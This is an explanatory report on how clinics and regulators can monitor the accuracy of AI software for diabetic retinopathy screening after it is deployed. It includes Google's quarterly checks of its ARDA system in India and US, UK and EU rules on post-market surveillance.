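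The ungradable rate can mislead if the software's quality check is lax. In Punjab, Duggal's team reported that monthly agreement between the software and the graders on image quality rose from a kappa of 0 in February to 0.74 in June, and was 0.69 overall. Yet the software marked as unreadable only 4 of the 50 eyes that the graders could not read, and those counts give an overall kappa of about 0.14. A clinic should therefore have a person check a few dozen of the pictures the software accepted from time to time.

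The referral rate also takes no extra work to collect. Guan and colleagues call this kind of check unsupervised monitoring because it compares the software's recent outputs with earlier ones and doesn't require the correct answers. A sudden rise in referrals usually means something about the images or patients has changed, but it doesn't show what. A steady rate can also hide a problem, for example if blurred pictures cause more missed cases while a new camera causes more false alarms.

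Supervised monitoring uses graded cases and raises an alarm when

current accuracy < accuracy in the original test − tolerance

The tolerance has to be larger than the variation expected by chance. At a small clinic with five cases a month, one missed case lowers that month's sensitivity by 20 points, so the clinic can apply this rule only to results collected over years.

A clinic that already has human graders can run the software silently before relying on it. The software reads every picture, but staff act only on the human grades, as at the London breast screening sites in Google's study. About 320 visits are enough to estimate a referral rate near 30% to within five percentage points, which would take the clinic with 500 visits a year about eight months. The clinic can also see how often the software rejects local pictures and where its flags differ from the graders' referrals. Those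 disagreements are worth reviewing, but reviewing only them would miss any disease that both the software and the graders overlooked.

Clinics without graders, which include many American primary care practices, can't do this. They can send a random sample of pictures to an outside reading centre, or share the work with similar clinics. Ten clinics with 500 visits a year each and Atlanta's prevalence would together have about 615 cases in a year, enough to estimate sensitivity to within 2.4 percentage points.

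Pooling can hide a single bad clinic, however. If the software finds 92% of disease cases at nine clinics and 72% at the tenth, the pooled figure is 90%. With about 60 cases each, the clinics could still detect a 20-point gap by comparing their separate results, but not a five-point one. They should also use the same camera and dilation policy, because otherwise the pooled figure may not be accurate for any of them.

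### Google's quarterly checks in India

Google kept checking its ARDA system after installation. The system had screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu, in partnership with Aravind Eye Hospitals, when Brant, Singh and colleagues published *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* in 2025. About once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023, the team drew a random sample of photographs, and three American ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 graded each photograph. The final sample had 4,537 patients from 45 sites, including vision centres, diabetes clinics and large hospitals. The sites used three makes of camera.

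For severe or proliferative disease, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It graded four of the 146 patients with such disease as moderate, but moderate disease also led to referral, so all 146 would have been referred to a specialist clinic. With only 146 patients, the true rate of missed referrals could still be as high as 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease since 2019. At a 2% miss rate, it would also have missed about 450.

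For sight-threatening disease, a wider category that includes macular oedema, the sensitivity was 95.9%, and 3.7% of the 398 patients, about 15 people, would not have been referred.

This is good evidence that an algorithm can work well across many sites, although several conditions favoured it. The developers had trained ARDA on images from an American collection and three Indian hospitals, so its training data already included Indian patients. Staff tried up to three photographs of each eye without drops and dilated the pupils if all three failed. The evidence is much weaker for a clinic that never uses drops or whose patients are unlike those in the training images.

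The accuracy figures also leave out the hardest cases. Brant and colleagues calculated them only for readable images, and included an image in the study only if the three graders agreed on it. The software rejected 20.9% of patients' images, compared with 13.1% for the graders. It rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. The developers had made the quality check strict so that the disease detector would receive better images, and the researchers say each institution could in principle adjust it.

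The paper gives no accuracy figures for individual sites, and the sample was too small to produce useful ones. It had about 100 patients per site, of whom only three had severe or proliferative disease. Each quarterly sample had about eight such patients. If sensitivity had dropped from 97% to 85% for one quarter, the expected number of undergraded cases in that sample would have risen from about zero to about one, a change too small to detect. This kind of sampling measures long-term average performance well. To find one failing site quickly, the programme would also need to track each site's ungradable and referral rates, which it could do with all 600,000 patients.

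Brant and colleagues recommend that every company selling such software publish how well the software performs in use, and they believe theirs is the first large report of this kind for AI in eye care. Some of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily, so an outside audit of the same pictures would make the findings more credible.

### Rules on testing and monitoring

Regulators place most of the duty to monitor on manufacturers. The US FDA does not require a clinic to test an authorised product on its own patients before using it. It requires makers of retinal screening software to supply training in how to take usable pictures, but it does not check whether each clinic's staff follow that training. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can agree with the agency in advance on which updates it will make and how it will test them, and then release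 them without a new application. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use.

Until recently, monitoring in the United States would have had little data to use. Brant and colleagues cite a database of 107 million patients that recorded only 3,440 billed AI eye screenings from 2019 to 2023 across all FDA-approved products.

Great Britain tightened its rules in June 2025. Manufacturers of medical devices must now run a surveillance system for products in use and report serious incidents within 15 days. A separate NHS standard requires organisations that install health software to assess the clinical risks of using it. They must therefore consider local conditions, but the standard does not require them to measure the software's accuracy.

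The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also gives duties to users. It treats most AI medical devices as high-risk. Hospitals must monitor how such a system operates, tell the provider about risks, and make sure that any input data they control suit the system's intended purpose. For eye screening, that could reasonably include checking the quality of the photographs. The duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028.

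Hospital accreditors have come closest to asking for local checks. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group. It asks hospitals to assess AI tools for risk and bias and monitor their quality after installation. The American College of Radiology has a recognition scheme for imaging departments that includes testing AI products locally before use. Both are voluntary and suit organisations with staff to spare. Much of the eye screening done by software without a human reader takes place in primary care clinics, which have the fewest patients to test it on.
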